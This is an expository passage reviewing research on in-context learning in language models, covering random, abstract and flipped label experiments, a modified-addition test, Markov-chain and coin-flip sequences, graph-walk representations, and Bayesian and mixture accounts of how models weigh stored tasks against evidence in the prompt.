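Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition as using the examples' inputs and labels but not their pairing. If a model only recognises the task, shuffling the labels among the examples should not change its answer.

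Suppose the prompt contains film reviews with labels, and the query is a favourable review:

| Labels in the prompt | Recognition alone | Learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | positive or negative, about equally likely |
| Abstract (favourable reviews are "1", others "0") | no basis for choosing | 1 |
| Flipped (favourable reviews are "negative") | positive | negative |

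When examples have correct labels, a model can succeed either by recognising the task or by learning it, so experiments change the labels to separate the two abilities. With random labels the model can only use recognition, and with abstract labels it can only use learning. With flipped labels, the two abilities give opposite answers. Pan and colleagues randomly reassign the abstract symbols for every prompt because they found that models tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

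Recognition here is narrower than retrieval in the Markov-chain experiments, where bigram retrieval depends on which symbol followed which. If a language model used the pairing of inputs and labels to pick out a stored task, that would register as learning in these tests. Pan and colleagues accept that some of what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

For example, a model that already knew the labels tracked sentiment could learn from one review that "1" means favourable. A model that didn't know this would need more examples, because the labels could track length, topic or something else. If 1,000 yes-or-no features were equally plausible, and either label could mean "yes", each example would rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. About 11 examples would be enough, and the model would have learned only which of its stored features to use.

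### Early results, with up to 32 examples

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) started the debate by reporting that random labels barely lowered accuracy. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show the model the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, and that models do not learn new tasks from a prompt. Their main experiments used 16 examples, and only one of their models, GPT-3, had more than 20 billion parameters.

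Pan and colleagues tested three families of models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets, giving them 8, 16 or 32 examples. With random labels, accuracy was nearly the same at every model size and number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did not improve as examples were added, but large ones improved steeply. At 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Learning was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

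In the largest models, accuracy with abstract labels overtook accuracy with random labels at around 16 examples. The two accuracies were measured with different prompts, so this crossing is not a point where a model changed strategy. With correct labels, a model could either recognise the task or learn it from the examples, however many it was given.

The flat curve for random labels is also ambiguous, because random labels mislead a model that learns from them. Accuracy could stay the same if adding examples improved recognition but also increased the harm from learning the random labels.

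Flipped labels allow a more direct comparison. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts with 16 examples per class. They scored answers against the correct labels, so a model that perfectly followed a prompt with every label flipped would score 0%. The score of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all flipped. GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, which suggests that the examples weakened their preference for the correct labels, formed in pretraining, without reversing it.

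Larger models again gained more from extra examples when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Wei and colleagues also had models classify lists of 16 numbers by an unstated linear rule, a task unrelated to language. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 points, and smaller ones by at most 9.

### Random labels in longer prompts

In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) measured performance at every number of examples that would fit in the prompt. This takes no more computation than running one long prompt, because the model's prediction for the tenth label tests its performance with nine examples.

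Random labels did more harm as the prompt grew. With the prompt full, they lowered the log likelihood of Llama 2 70B's answers by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics, compared with correct labels. With natural logarithms, this means random labels typically divided the probability the model gave the right label by about 1.7 on reviews and 2.2 on news. Some small models improved at first with random labels, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to task recognition, but they still did worse than with correct labels.

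Accuracy often changed much less than these probabilities. A simple mixture of recognition and learning would explain this. Suppose recognition gives "positive" a probability of 90%, while learning from random labels gives it 50%. If each has half the weight, the combined probability is 70%. The model is less confident but still answers "positive", as it would with any weight on recognition above zero. Accuracy falls only if the model also fits accidental patterns in the random labels. Measuring only accuracy can therefore miss much of the shift.

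Lin and Lee found that accuracy with random labels eventually fell as prompts grew longer, as their theory of bounded efficacy predicts. They generated data for five datasets with Min and colleagues' code and tested GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and two Mistral models on prompts well beyond the earlier limit of 32 examples. Accuracy began to fall after far fewer examples with random labels than with correct ones, so a general weakness on long prompts would not explain the result.

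Min and colleagues' finding therefore holds for short prompts but not for long ones. The same limit applies to Pan and colleagues' flat curve, which stops at 32 examples.

### A sum that is always one too high

Lin and Lee's clearest test used a changed form of addition. They gave GPT-4 examples with two-digit numbers, such as 73(?)80=154, in which the answer is always the sum plus one, and asked it to complete another. The prompt did not explain the symbol "(?)".

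Measured against ordinary addition, the error fell from 75.0% with no examples to 33.9% with two, then rose to 85.1% with 16. Measured against the changed rule, it fell from 100% to 16.8%. No answer can satisfy both rules, so these error rates also give the share of answers that followed each one:

| Examples | Ordinary sum | Sum plus one | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
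| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

The first example may mainly have led GPT-4 to give an answer, so the early improvement may have little to do with finding the right task among several. Lin and Lee print four replies to prompts without examples, and three contain a request for the missing rule or examples instead of a number. Some of the other errors were arithmetic mistakes, such as 187 for 96 and 41.

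The later change is much better evidence. Between two and eight examples, the share of answers that were ordinary sums fell by 45 percentage points, and the share that followed the changed rule rose by 72. The odds went from about 16 to 1 in favour of ordinary addition to nearly 4 to 1 against it. With 16 examples, they had reached only 5.6 to 1 against.

Even one example in these prompts contradicts ordinary addition, so a predictor that treated the examples as error-free would rule out addition after the first one. GPT-4's behaviour makes more sense if it allowed for errors in the examples or did not check them exactly. The new rule still uses addition, so at 16 examples GPT-4 had probably added a correction to the task it recognised at the start, which is a smaller step than learning an operation from scratch.

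Each percentage is an average over many prompts, so the 39.5% at four examples could mean that GPT-4 might have used either rule on most prompts, or that it consistently used the new rule on some and ordinary addition on others.

Language models also show early ascent. Lin and Lee cite GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They suggest that one example can lead a model to the wrong task. When they gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana, it answered in Korean that bananas are yellow instead of translating the question.

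One such reply shows that the mistake is possible but does not explain the LAMBADA result. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie and colleagues, 2022) attributes that kind of drop to the unusual structure of a prompt with examples, which distracts the model at first.

### How far flipped labels can go

Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training. Kossen and colleagues disagree, although models in their experiments also followed flipped labels more often than chance. The dispute is partly about whether overriding means that most answers follow the flipped labels, as Wei and colleagues assume, or that the model eventually becomes as confident with flipped labels as with correct ones. Kossen and colleagues use the second test and find that models don't reach the same confidence with flipped labels.

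Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is, from zero for a certain prediction to 0.69 nats for an even choice between two labels. With full prompts of film reviews, Llama 2 7B's entropy was 0.52 nats higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. If the model was almost certain with correct labels, it split its probability roughly 79% to 21% with flipped ones. For the 70B model the gap was only 0.17 nats, or about 96% to 4% on the same assumption, so it came close to overcoming its training on this task. On news topics, which have four labels, the 70B model's gap was 1.00 nat.

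The curves levelled off before the prompt was full, so Kossen and colleagues doubt that more examples would close the gap. This conflicts with the simple calculation of posterior odds, in which evidence from added examples eventually outweighs any finite prior preference.

Their other main experiment suggests a possible reason for the plateau. They switched labels within the prompt and compared predictions after equal numbers of correct and flipped examples, with the correct ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. A learner that assumed a single fixed rule would make the same prediction in all three cases, but the models favoured whichever labels came last. If each new example reduced the weight of all earlier ones by 5%, their total weight could never exceed that of 20 full-weight examples. The evidence would then stop growing, so a strong preference from training would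 never disappear completely. Kossen and colleagues do not propose this as the cause of the plateau, but it would account for both results.

The regression networks in *When Context Sticks* had the opposite problem, in that old examples interfered with a new rule. But those networks had trained only on sequences with a single rule, while ordinary text changes subject often enough to make recent information more useful.

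Arbitrary labels were easier for the models than flipped ones but harder than correct ones, as we would expect if training had given the models no preference about arbitrary labels to overcome. Telling a model that the labels were flipped helped it at first, but made no difference once it had enough examples.

### Does one ability replace the other?

The results so far fit a changing mixture of recognition and learning better than a complete switch from one to the other. At 16 examples, GPT-4 still gave the ordinary sum 15% of the time, and with flipped labels the stored preference still had some influence in full prompts. But recognition and learning may also use different information, in which case there is no reason for one to fade when the other appears.

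In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider separately whether the model recognises the task and whether the prompt contains an example similar to the query. To measure recognition, they convert the model's internal vectors at the labels into words. In a prompt about countries and their capitals, for instance, they check whether "capital" ranks near the top in any layer. The word ranked first when the labels were real cities but not when they were "foo" and "bar".

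When a model recognised the task and no example resembled the query, one example gave much better results than an instruction alone, and further examples added little. When it did not recognise the task, it copied the label of a similar example. More examples then helped because they made a close match more likely, as in the small classification networks.

Zhao and colleagues added the query itself to the prompt with a wrong label. Accuracy fell, with smaller models tending to copy the wrong label and larger ones tending to rely on what they already knew. This is compatible with the finding that larger models follow flipped labels more readily, because 32 flipped labels are stronger evidence of a rule than one wrong label among six examples, which could be a mistake.

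The number of examples needed also depends on the task. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-7B on two tasks in *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*. The model had to name a country's capital in one, and in the other answer 1 if a string of letters had at least six characters and 0 if it was shorter. Accuracy on capitals rose from 0% to 70% after one example and improved only slightly after that. Accuracy on string length passed 80% only after more than seven examples.

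Researchers looked for a task vector by copying the vector at the end of a prompt with examples into a prompt without any. For capitals, a vector from a prompt with three or more examples restored full accuracy. For string length, the model stayed near chance. Copying the vectors at every example's answer worked better, which suggests that the model stored information about the rule at each example instead of combining it in one place.

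The results of Zheng and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that tasks defined by several examples have no task vector. On strings made up of two letters, the model scored 78% with real examples, 66% with the vectors from all the answers and 61% with a single vector averaged over many prompts. Chance was 50%, so the single vector still carried some of the rule. When the task was to judge whether a digit was at least five, the averaged vector did slightly better than the separate ones, with 62% against 60%.

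In the capitals task, vectors at the answers also carried useful information in earlier layers, before that information was combined in one vector, so the two mechanisms can operate in the same prompt. But the comparison is between an easy, familiar task and a harder, new one, so it doesn't show a model moving from one mechanism to the other as examples are added.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* distinguishes induction heads from heads that build task summaries, which suggests that learning and recognition rely partly on different heads. The match is only approximate, because a summary can contain information learned from the pairing of inputs and labels, as the averaged vectors for string length did. Finding separate heads would also not show how a model's reliance on each group changes with the number of examples.

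### Competition during training is a different matter

Some language-model studies describe recognition and learning as competing, but they compare checkpoints from training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters at 17 points in their training. One test used random labels and the other used abstract labels, each with 16 examples. The study counted competition whenever accuracy rose by more than one point on one test and fell by more than one point on the other.

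The two accuracies moved in opposite directions in 38% of the intervals for Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B and in 56% for MiniCPM-2B. This is not strong evidence that one ability suppresses the other, because accuracies that fluctuated independently would also move in opposite directions about half the time, or somewhat less often if small changes were left out.

Models with more intense competition tended to do worse with correct labels at the end of training (correlation −0.59). In the Pythia family, competition was generally weaker in larger models. Larger models are also better at using examples, so size could explain part of the correlation.

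Wang and colleagues also averaged the predictions of two checkpoints of Pythia-1B, one given random labels and the other abstract labels. Accuracy was 56.3%, compared with 44.6% for the ordinary model with correct labels and 51.7% for Pythia-12B. Combining randomly chosen checkpoints still gave 52.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the best checkpoint for each ability.

This suggests that recognition and learning provide partly different information, and that a small model given correct labels does not combine them well. Some of the gain may have a simpler cause, because averaging two sets of predictions can cancel out unrelated biases, such as a preference for one label.

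### What else changes when the labels change

Experiments that change the labels often change other parts of the prompt too. Pan and colleagues used ordinary wording, such as "The sentiment is positive", with correct and random labels, but removed it with abstract labels so that nothing would reveal the task. The performance gap between random and abstract labels therefore reflects both the labels and the wording. With few examples, the model may do badly on the abstract prompt because it looks less like the training text. If so, more examples would teach the model the format as well as the rule. Wang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the same minimal format throughout.

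The choice of symbols also affects performance. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, numbers and letters worked better than punctuation marks, perhaps because they are more common as labels in ordinary text. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, models copied arbitrary labels only after one of them had repeated. Models may improve slowly with abstract labels partly because they first have to identify what counts as a label.

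Kossen and colleagues' test of a new task avoids most of these difficulties. They asked models to identify who had written each message in a private conversation between two of the researchers. Neither the messages nor the link between each name and its writing style could have been in the training text. All but one of the models did better than chance, and performance improved with more examples. The models may already have known which features of style tend to distinguish writers, but they had to learn from the prompt which writer had which features.

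Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuned versions were better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar", and the smallest gained 9.6 points. But they were worse at following flipped labels. When every label was flipped, the original models' scores fell as low as 31%, while the tuned versions never fell below chance.

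Instruction tuning therefore seems to improve learning but increase the model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of words even more. In terms of posterior odds, it raises the prior odds against flipped labels, so a number of examples that is enough before tuning may be too few afterwards. A tuned model may also treat flipped labels as the user's mistake, so continuing to answer "positive" for a favourable review doesn't show that it failed to detect the pattern. GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned when it adopted the changed addition rule, but the symbol "(?)" has no ordinary meaning to conflict with that rule.

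### Prompts with hundreds of examples

The flipped-label results above come from models released in 2023 or earlier, whose prompts could hold far fewer examples than those of current models. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave 100 or 200 examples to four somewhat newer instruction-tuned models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each item had seven or eight attributes, each rated low, medium or high, and a hidden rule based on only a few of them determined whether the item belonged to a class. For example, an item might belong if one attribute was high and another was low or medium.

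The researchers checked that the examples were enough to identify each rule uniquely, so an ideal learner would make no mistakes. The models predicted new items with 67% to 83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They had learned a good deal from the prompt, but much less than an ideal learner would have.

When asked to state the rule, the models almost never gave a correct one. They named an average of about seven attributes as relevant, nearly all of them. Predictions from their stated rules were only 50% to 63% accurate. The models' direct predictions therefore did not depend on a rule they could state.

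They might instead have compared each new item with similar examples, as Zhao and colleagues describe. Copying the labels of identical examples would not be enough, because seven attributes with three values each allow 2,187 different items, and even 200 examples would cover less than a tenth of them. But items that share most of their attributes often belong to the same class, so the models could use similar examples to predict fairly accurately without identifying the rule.

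Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state rules and predict labels. On new rules of the same kind, the model went from stating none correctly to stating 97% correctly, and its label accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. The prompts were equally informative before and after fine-tuning, so the original model was not limited by the number of examples.

This experiment has no flipped labels and no short prompts for comparison, so it can't show where a switch from recognition to learning might occur. It does show that a model given hundreds of examples can still fall far short of the rule they define. These results are consistent with the main finding from 2023, that large models learn from the pairing of inputs and labels. It is not yet known whether current frontier models would follow flipped labels with full confidence after several hundred examples.

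## What do language models do with artificial sequences that carry no labels?

Some researchers have given pretrained language models the kind of data used in the small-network studies, such as random Markov chains and coin tosses. These sequences have no labels to change, so the researchers compare the model's predictions with the exact probabilities. A language model can't have stored a random transition matrix, so it has no matching task to retrieve. It does have tendencies from training, such as listing the days of the week in order, and a change of strategy is easiest to see when the sequence conflicts with one of these tendencies.

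### Markov chains written as digits

Park and colleagues also tested three Llama 3.1 models from 2024, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on 300 sequences from the ten-state source they had used for their small networks. They wrote the states as the digits 0 to 9, separated by commas, and ignored any probability the models assigned to other tokens.

When the prompt did not mention Markov chains, the models predicted better than unigram estimation but worse than bigram estimation, and larger models did better. Two other prompts described the process as Markovian, and one added that the next state depends only on the one before it. Both prompts clearly reduced the error of the 70-billion-parameter model.

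Several kinds of predictor could produce an error between those of unigram and bigram estimation, including a fixed mixture of the two, a model that uses unigrams on some sequences and bigrams on others, and a bigram estimator with a short memory. If the bigram estimator used only the last ten visits to each state, its error (with the truth first in the divergence) would level off at about 0.2 nats, between 0.33 for ideal unigram estimation and 0.08 for bigram counts over 400 symbols.

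Park and colleagues do not identify the algorithm the language models use, but suggest decomposing the models' predictions as they did for the small networks. Digits may also be a poor choice of symbol, because 3 often follows 2 in ordinary text and a model may give that transition a higher probability from the start.

*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) reports that Llama models' average loss on ten random four-state chains fell rapidly as the sequence grew. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) derives a bound on this kind of error and tests how the error shrinks with length. Both results are consistent with a model using a single estimate that improves with more data, but averaging over chains could hide changes of strategy that happen at different lengths in different chains.

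### From random-looking flips to a repeated pattern

Bigelow and colleagues found a much sharper change in early GPT-3.5 models. In one task, the model continued a list of heads and tails that might come from a fair coin or from a non-random algorithm. In the other, it judged whether a list was random. The lists repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails, and the researchers varied the lists' length.

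With little context, the models' flips looked random but differed from those of a real coin. One model, text-davinci-003, avoided long runs, as people do when they invent random sequences. Its output was closer to a rule in which each flip tends to offset the previous five than to independent tosses. After four tails in five flips, for example, this rule gives tails a probability of 20%.

With more context, the models began to repeat the pattern. Only three of the 64 possible six-flip continuations follow the pattern, and the researchers measured the total probability that each model assigned to those three. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, this probability stayed low at first and then rose to nearly 100%. For text-davinci-003, it rose more smoothly on longer patterns and did not reach 100%.

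In the judgement task, text-davinci-003 gave a high probability that a patterned list was random until the list reached a certain length, then quickly switched to a low probability. That length differed between patterns. On 20 truly random lists, its average probability for "random" stayed at about 60% as the lists grew, so length alone did not cause the switch. Among the open models tested, only a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model trained on rankings of alternative answers showed the same sharp change.

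Averaging, as in the earlier coin example, would produce a change just as sharp as this one, although Bigelow and colleagues take the sharpness as a sign that the model selects a single hypothesis. If the alternatives are a fair coin and one fixed pattern, every flip that fits the pattern doubles the pattern's odds, so its probability climbs from 10% to 90% within seven flips. Averaging looks gradual in their illustration because the pattern's probability starts at 25%. If it started at 0.1%, it would reach 3% after five flips, 51% after ten and 97% after 15.

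Some changes are harder to explain because they came so late. The smallest model, text-ada-001, changed its judgement at about 50 flips on nearly every pattern. An ideal learner that needed 50 flips would have to start with odds of $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion to one, against the pattern. The model must have drawn much less evidence from each flip than it could have.

A single estimator could also learn the pattern by counting what follows each pair of flips. With add-one counting, its probability of correctly continuing the pattern "heads, tails, tails" for six flips would be about 15% after six flips of context, 32% after 12, 66% after 39 and 84% after 99. This curve has no early plateau, so the behaviour of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct looks more like one strategy replacing another. The smoother curves of text-davinci-003 are closer to what counting alone would produce.

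### Coins with an unknown bias

If the flips of a biased coin follow no pattern, the model needs to estimate only the probability of heads. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models with up to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. With no example flips in the prompt, all of them favoured heads. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt had little effect on models without instruction tuning, but as few as three example flips improved their predictions considerably.

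The researchers then changed the bias from 75% heads for the first 50 flips to 25% for the next 50, and the models' predictions followed the change. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which gives old and new flips equal weight, adapted too slowly to match the models. A version that multiplies the old counts by a factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly.

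The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. At 0.88, all past flips together never carry more weight than about eight new ones, so the discount is stronger than Gupta and colleagues suggest when they call it slight. On a coin with a constant 75% bias, an estimate with this discount would keep fluctuating by about 11 percentage points, compared with about four for an equal-weight average of 100 flips. More context would soon stop helping, even though the model used the same rule throughout. A similarly short memory could explain why Llama fell short of bigram estimation on Markov chains.

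*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation. After 75 heads in 100 flips, for example, the ideal predicted chance of heads is 74.5%. The models' predictions moved in the right direction as flips accumulated, but smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, and larger models' often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

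Overshooting could mean that a larger model replaces its estimate with a rule such as "always heads", but the wording of the prompt offers a simpler explanation. The model had to predict the next flip by choosing an option, and the best choice for a coin that favours heads is always heads. A model trained to choose correct answers might therefore give heads a very high probability even if it had estimated the bias well.

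### Words on a graph

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, looked for changes inside the model as well as in its predictions. They placed unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a graph and gave Llama 3.1 8B a long list of words produced by walking from neighbour to neighbour. The main graphs were a four-by-four grid, a ring of ten words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. For rings, they listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk.

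They averaged the model's internal vectors for each word over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. By 1,400 tokens, the words on the grid formed a recognisable grid in the plot. To measure the change, the researchers used Dirichlet energy, the sum of squared distances between neighbouring words' vectors:

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2,$$

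where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy fell with context and reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Smaller Llama and Gemma 2 models behaved similarly.

The researchers scored predictions by the total probability given to valid neighbours. This score rose slowly and then quickly with the logarithm of context length. They located the change by fitting two straight lines, and found that the context length at which it occurred grew as a power of the graph's size.

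Simple copying would also produce a power law. Park, Lee and colleagues compare the model with a predictor that succeeds whenever the current word has appeared before. With $n$ words and $l$ tokens of context, the chance of this is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^l.$$

The copying predictor reaches 64% after 25 tokens with 25 words and 63% after 100 tokens with 100 words, so the number of tokens it needs to reach a given level grows in proportion to the number of words. The timing of Llama's improvement did not match this pattern. On hexagonal lattices, Llama generally did worse than the copying predictor, which could mean that it copied imperfectly rather than used a more sophisticated method.

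The researchers also suggest what they call a loose analogy with percolation, in which separate clusters suddenly join as connections are added. The analogy fits the grids especially poorly, because each step of a random walk starts where the last one ended, so the visited part of the graph is always connected.

### Weekdays in the wrong order

Their test with weekdays is closer to a switch from stored knowledge to the context. The researchers placed the seven days on a ring in shuffled order. At first, the model's predictions followed the ordinary week. This tendency fell quickly and then more slowly, while predictions that followed the new order took over.

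The model's internal representations changed less than its output. The two strongest directions still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Both orders remained represented while the output moved from one rule to the other. The model may have gradually reweighted two predictions, as in the posterior-odds calculation, which would not require it to discard the old rule.

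### Does the model use the map?

To test whether the map affects predictions, Park, Lee and colleagues moved a word's vector to another word's position along the two main directions. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Adjusting a third direction raised this to 68%. The map, or something that varies with it, therefore has some effect on the output.

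Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model doesn't need a map. A random walk on a graph is a Markov chain, and any word that followed "apple" earlier must be its neighbour. Induction heads can therefore solve the task by looking up earlier successors. Arditi reproduced the grid result in Llama 3.1 8B and disabled some of its 1,024 attention heads:

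| Heads disabled | Probability on valid neighbours |
|---|---|
| none | about 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| 4 strongest induction heads | 60% |
| 32 strongest induction heads | 40% |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | 30% |

Random guessing would score about 19%. Removing the induction heads left the grid intact, but removing the previous-token heads, which copy information from one position to the next, destroyed it. Arditi proposes that this copying creates the grid as a by-product, since the previous word is always a neighbour. When Arditi added to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors, a clear grid appeared after one step.

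This account explains the shape of the map better than when it appears. The previous-token heads are active from the start, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, and Arditi acknowledges that the account doesn't explain the delay.

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, a replication by the blogger jackransome, suggests that the model uses the map. Removing three directions that contained the map lowered the score from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. Disabling 32 of the copying heads lowered the score to 28%, and doing both lowered it to 20%. But the three directions come from the words' average vectors, so removing them may also make it harder for the model to identify the current word.

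### Using the map for something else

A model should be able to use a map for more than predicting the next step. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of geometry in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models continued a walk reliably when its last word came immediately before the prediction. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated its last word from the prediction, even though the map was just as clear.

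Induction heads could explain this difference, because the token they would have to look up is then a formatting token rather than a word on the graph.

Lepori and colleagues also gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word, which takes more than looking up successors. The open models were right about 40% of the time on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule explains only part of the failure. The frontier reasoning models of the time, which could work through the problem in writing, had partial success.

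In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 32 complete demonstrations of this task before the test, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. The words had different positions in each demonstration, so the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose for three Qwen3 models on all five types of graph, and demonstrations from differently shaped graphs also helped.

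A simple decoder could recover which words were neighbours in the test graph equally well with or without the demonstrations. But with demonstrations, this information moved to different directions in the model's internal vectors, and removing it harmed predictions more. The longer context changed how the model used its map of the graph rather than how well it had learned the graph. This differs from a change in which accumulating evidence favours a new hypothesis, because the demonstrations showed the task and contained no further evidence about the test graph.

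## Is the switch a change of algorithm, or one predictor weighing evidence?

A network's predictions can change along a sequence in at least three ways. The network may be a single Bayesian predictor whose posterior sharpens as evidence accumulates. It may be a fixed mixture of retrieval and estimation, with weights set in training, whose predictions change only because each strategy has more data. Or it may be a context-weighted mixture, in which the weights depend on the sequence.

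The earlier coin example distinguishes these accounts. The stored coins land heads 20% or 80% of the time, the coin being tossed is not one of them, and exactly 60% of the tosses are heads.

| Account | Prediction of heads after 10 tosses | After 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Single predictor, stored coins only | 76% | 80% |
| Single predictor, 1% prior for an unknown coin | 76% | 60% |
| Fixed mixture, half retrieval and half estimation | 67% | 70% |
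| Context-weighted mixture, starting at 99% retrieval | 76% | 60% |

With any fixed weights, the prediction would rise between 10 and 100 tosses, because both strategies' predictions rise. So in this example, a fixed mixture's prediction can't move towards a stored coin and later move away from it.

The context-weighted mixture gives the same numbers as the single predictor with a prior for unknown coins because the two are the same formula. With $S$ for a stored coin, $U$ for an unknown one and $x$ for the tosses so far,

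$$P(\text{heads}\mid x)=P(S\mid x)\,P(\text{heads}\mid x,S)+P(U\mid x)\,P(\text{heads}\mid x,U).$$

The left side is one predictor, and the right side is two strategies with weights that depend on the context.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, study a more general version for regression. Each prompt comes from one of several families of functions, such as straight lines or sums of polynomials. The ideal predictor averages each family's best prediction, weighted by the family's posterior probability. They prove that uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, leaving only the difficulty of learning the function within its family. The theorem assumes that the test task comes from the training mixture, so it doesn't cover families missing from training.

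A switch can therefore be both a change of strategy and ordinary Bayesian updating. Experiments can test whether the weights on retrieval and estimation change as the context grows, and whether those changes follow the posterior odds. A network could instead switch to estimation at a certain context length, regardless of the evidence. It would then give up retrieval even on familiar tasks, where the posterior odds favour keeping it. To tell whether separate circuits compute the strategies, experiments would have to examine the network's internals as well as its predictions.

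### Weights set by training

Wurgaft and colleagues give the most precise version of the fixed mixture. Their formula predicts the network's output $h$ by averaging a memorising predictor $M$, which uses retrieval, and a generalising predictor $G$, which uses estimation:

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\bigl(1-\sigma(\eta)\bigr)\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

where the log odds in favour of memorising are

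$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs and taking the smallest file size. The memorising predictor needs all the stored tasks, so its file grows with task diversity.

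Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As $N$ grows, the advantage in loss can outweigh the complexity, and the network moves to memorising. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the number of steps at which this happens:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\ln 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that the time of the change would grow faster than linearly with task diversity, and they found this in networks trained on the urn task. The two changes that came latest deviated from the predicted times.

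The formula has only three fitted parameters: $\alpha$ sets how quickly the returns to further training diminish, $\beta$ sets how the penalty grows with complexity, and $\gamma$ scales the evidence from training. One set of values covers checkpoints from 11 training runs. Park and colleagues' weighted sums need new weights for every checkpoint, which would require more than 900 parameters for many of these maps.

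Wurgaft and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the networks' across 72 maps, and the mean scores were an $R^2$ of 0.97 in regression, an agreement of 0.92 in classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions, so a formula that put every probability too close to the average could still score 1. The fitted weights also correlated at 0.98 or more with the relative distance between the network and the two predictors, which had not been used in the fit.

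Wurgaft and colleagues also argue that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Raventós and colleagues called estimation "non-Bayesian" because the ideal predictor for their training data would retrieve tasks seen in training. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that a learner that prefers simple solutions can be Bayesian and still learn to estimate.

### What fits on familiar tasks leave open

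Wurgaft and colleagues' formula uses the same weights for every prediction in a sequence. A fully Bayesian learner would treat the weights from training as prior odds and update them using the current sequence.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their model to familiar sequences, where updating the weights would make little difference. Suppose a predictor starts with equal weights on retrieval and estimation, and a coin it has stored, with an 80% chance of heads, produces 80 heads in 100 tosses. Updating raises the weight on retrieval from 50% to 83%, but the prediction of heads only moves from 79.7% to 79.9%. If an unfamiliar coin produces 60 heads instead, updating removes almost all the weight from retrieval, and the prediction falls from 70% to 60%. An almost perfect fit on familiar tasks therefore doesn't rule out large changes in the weights on unfamiliar ones.

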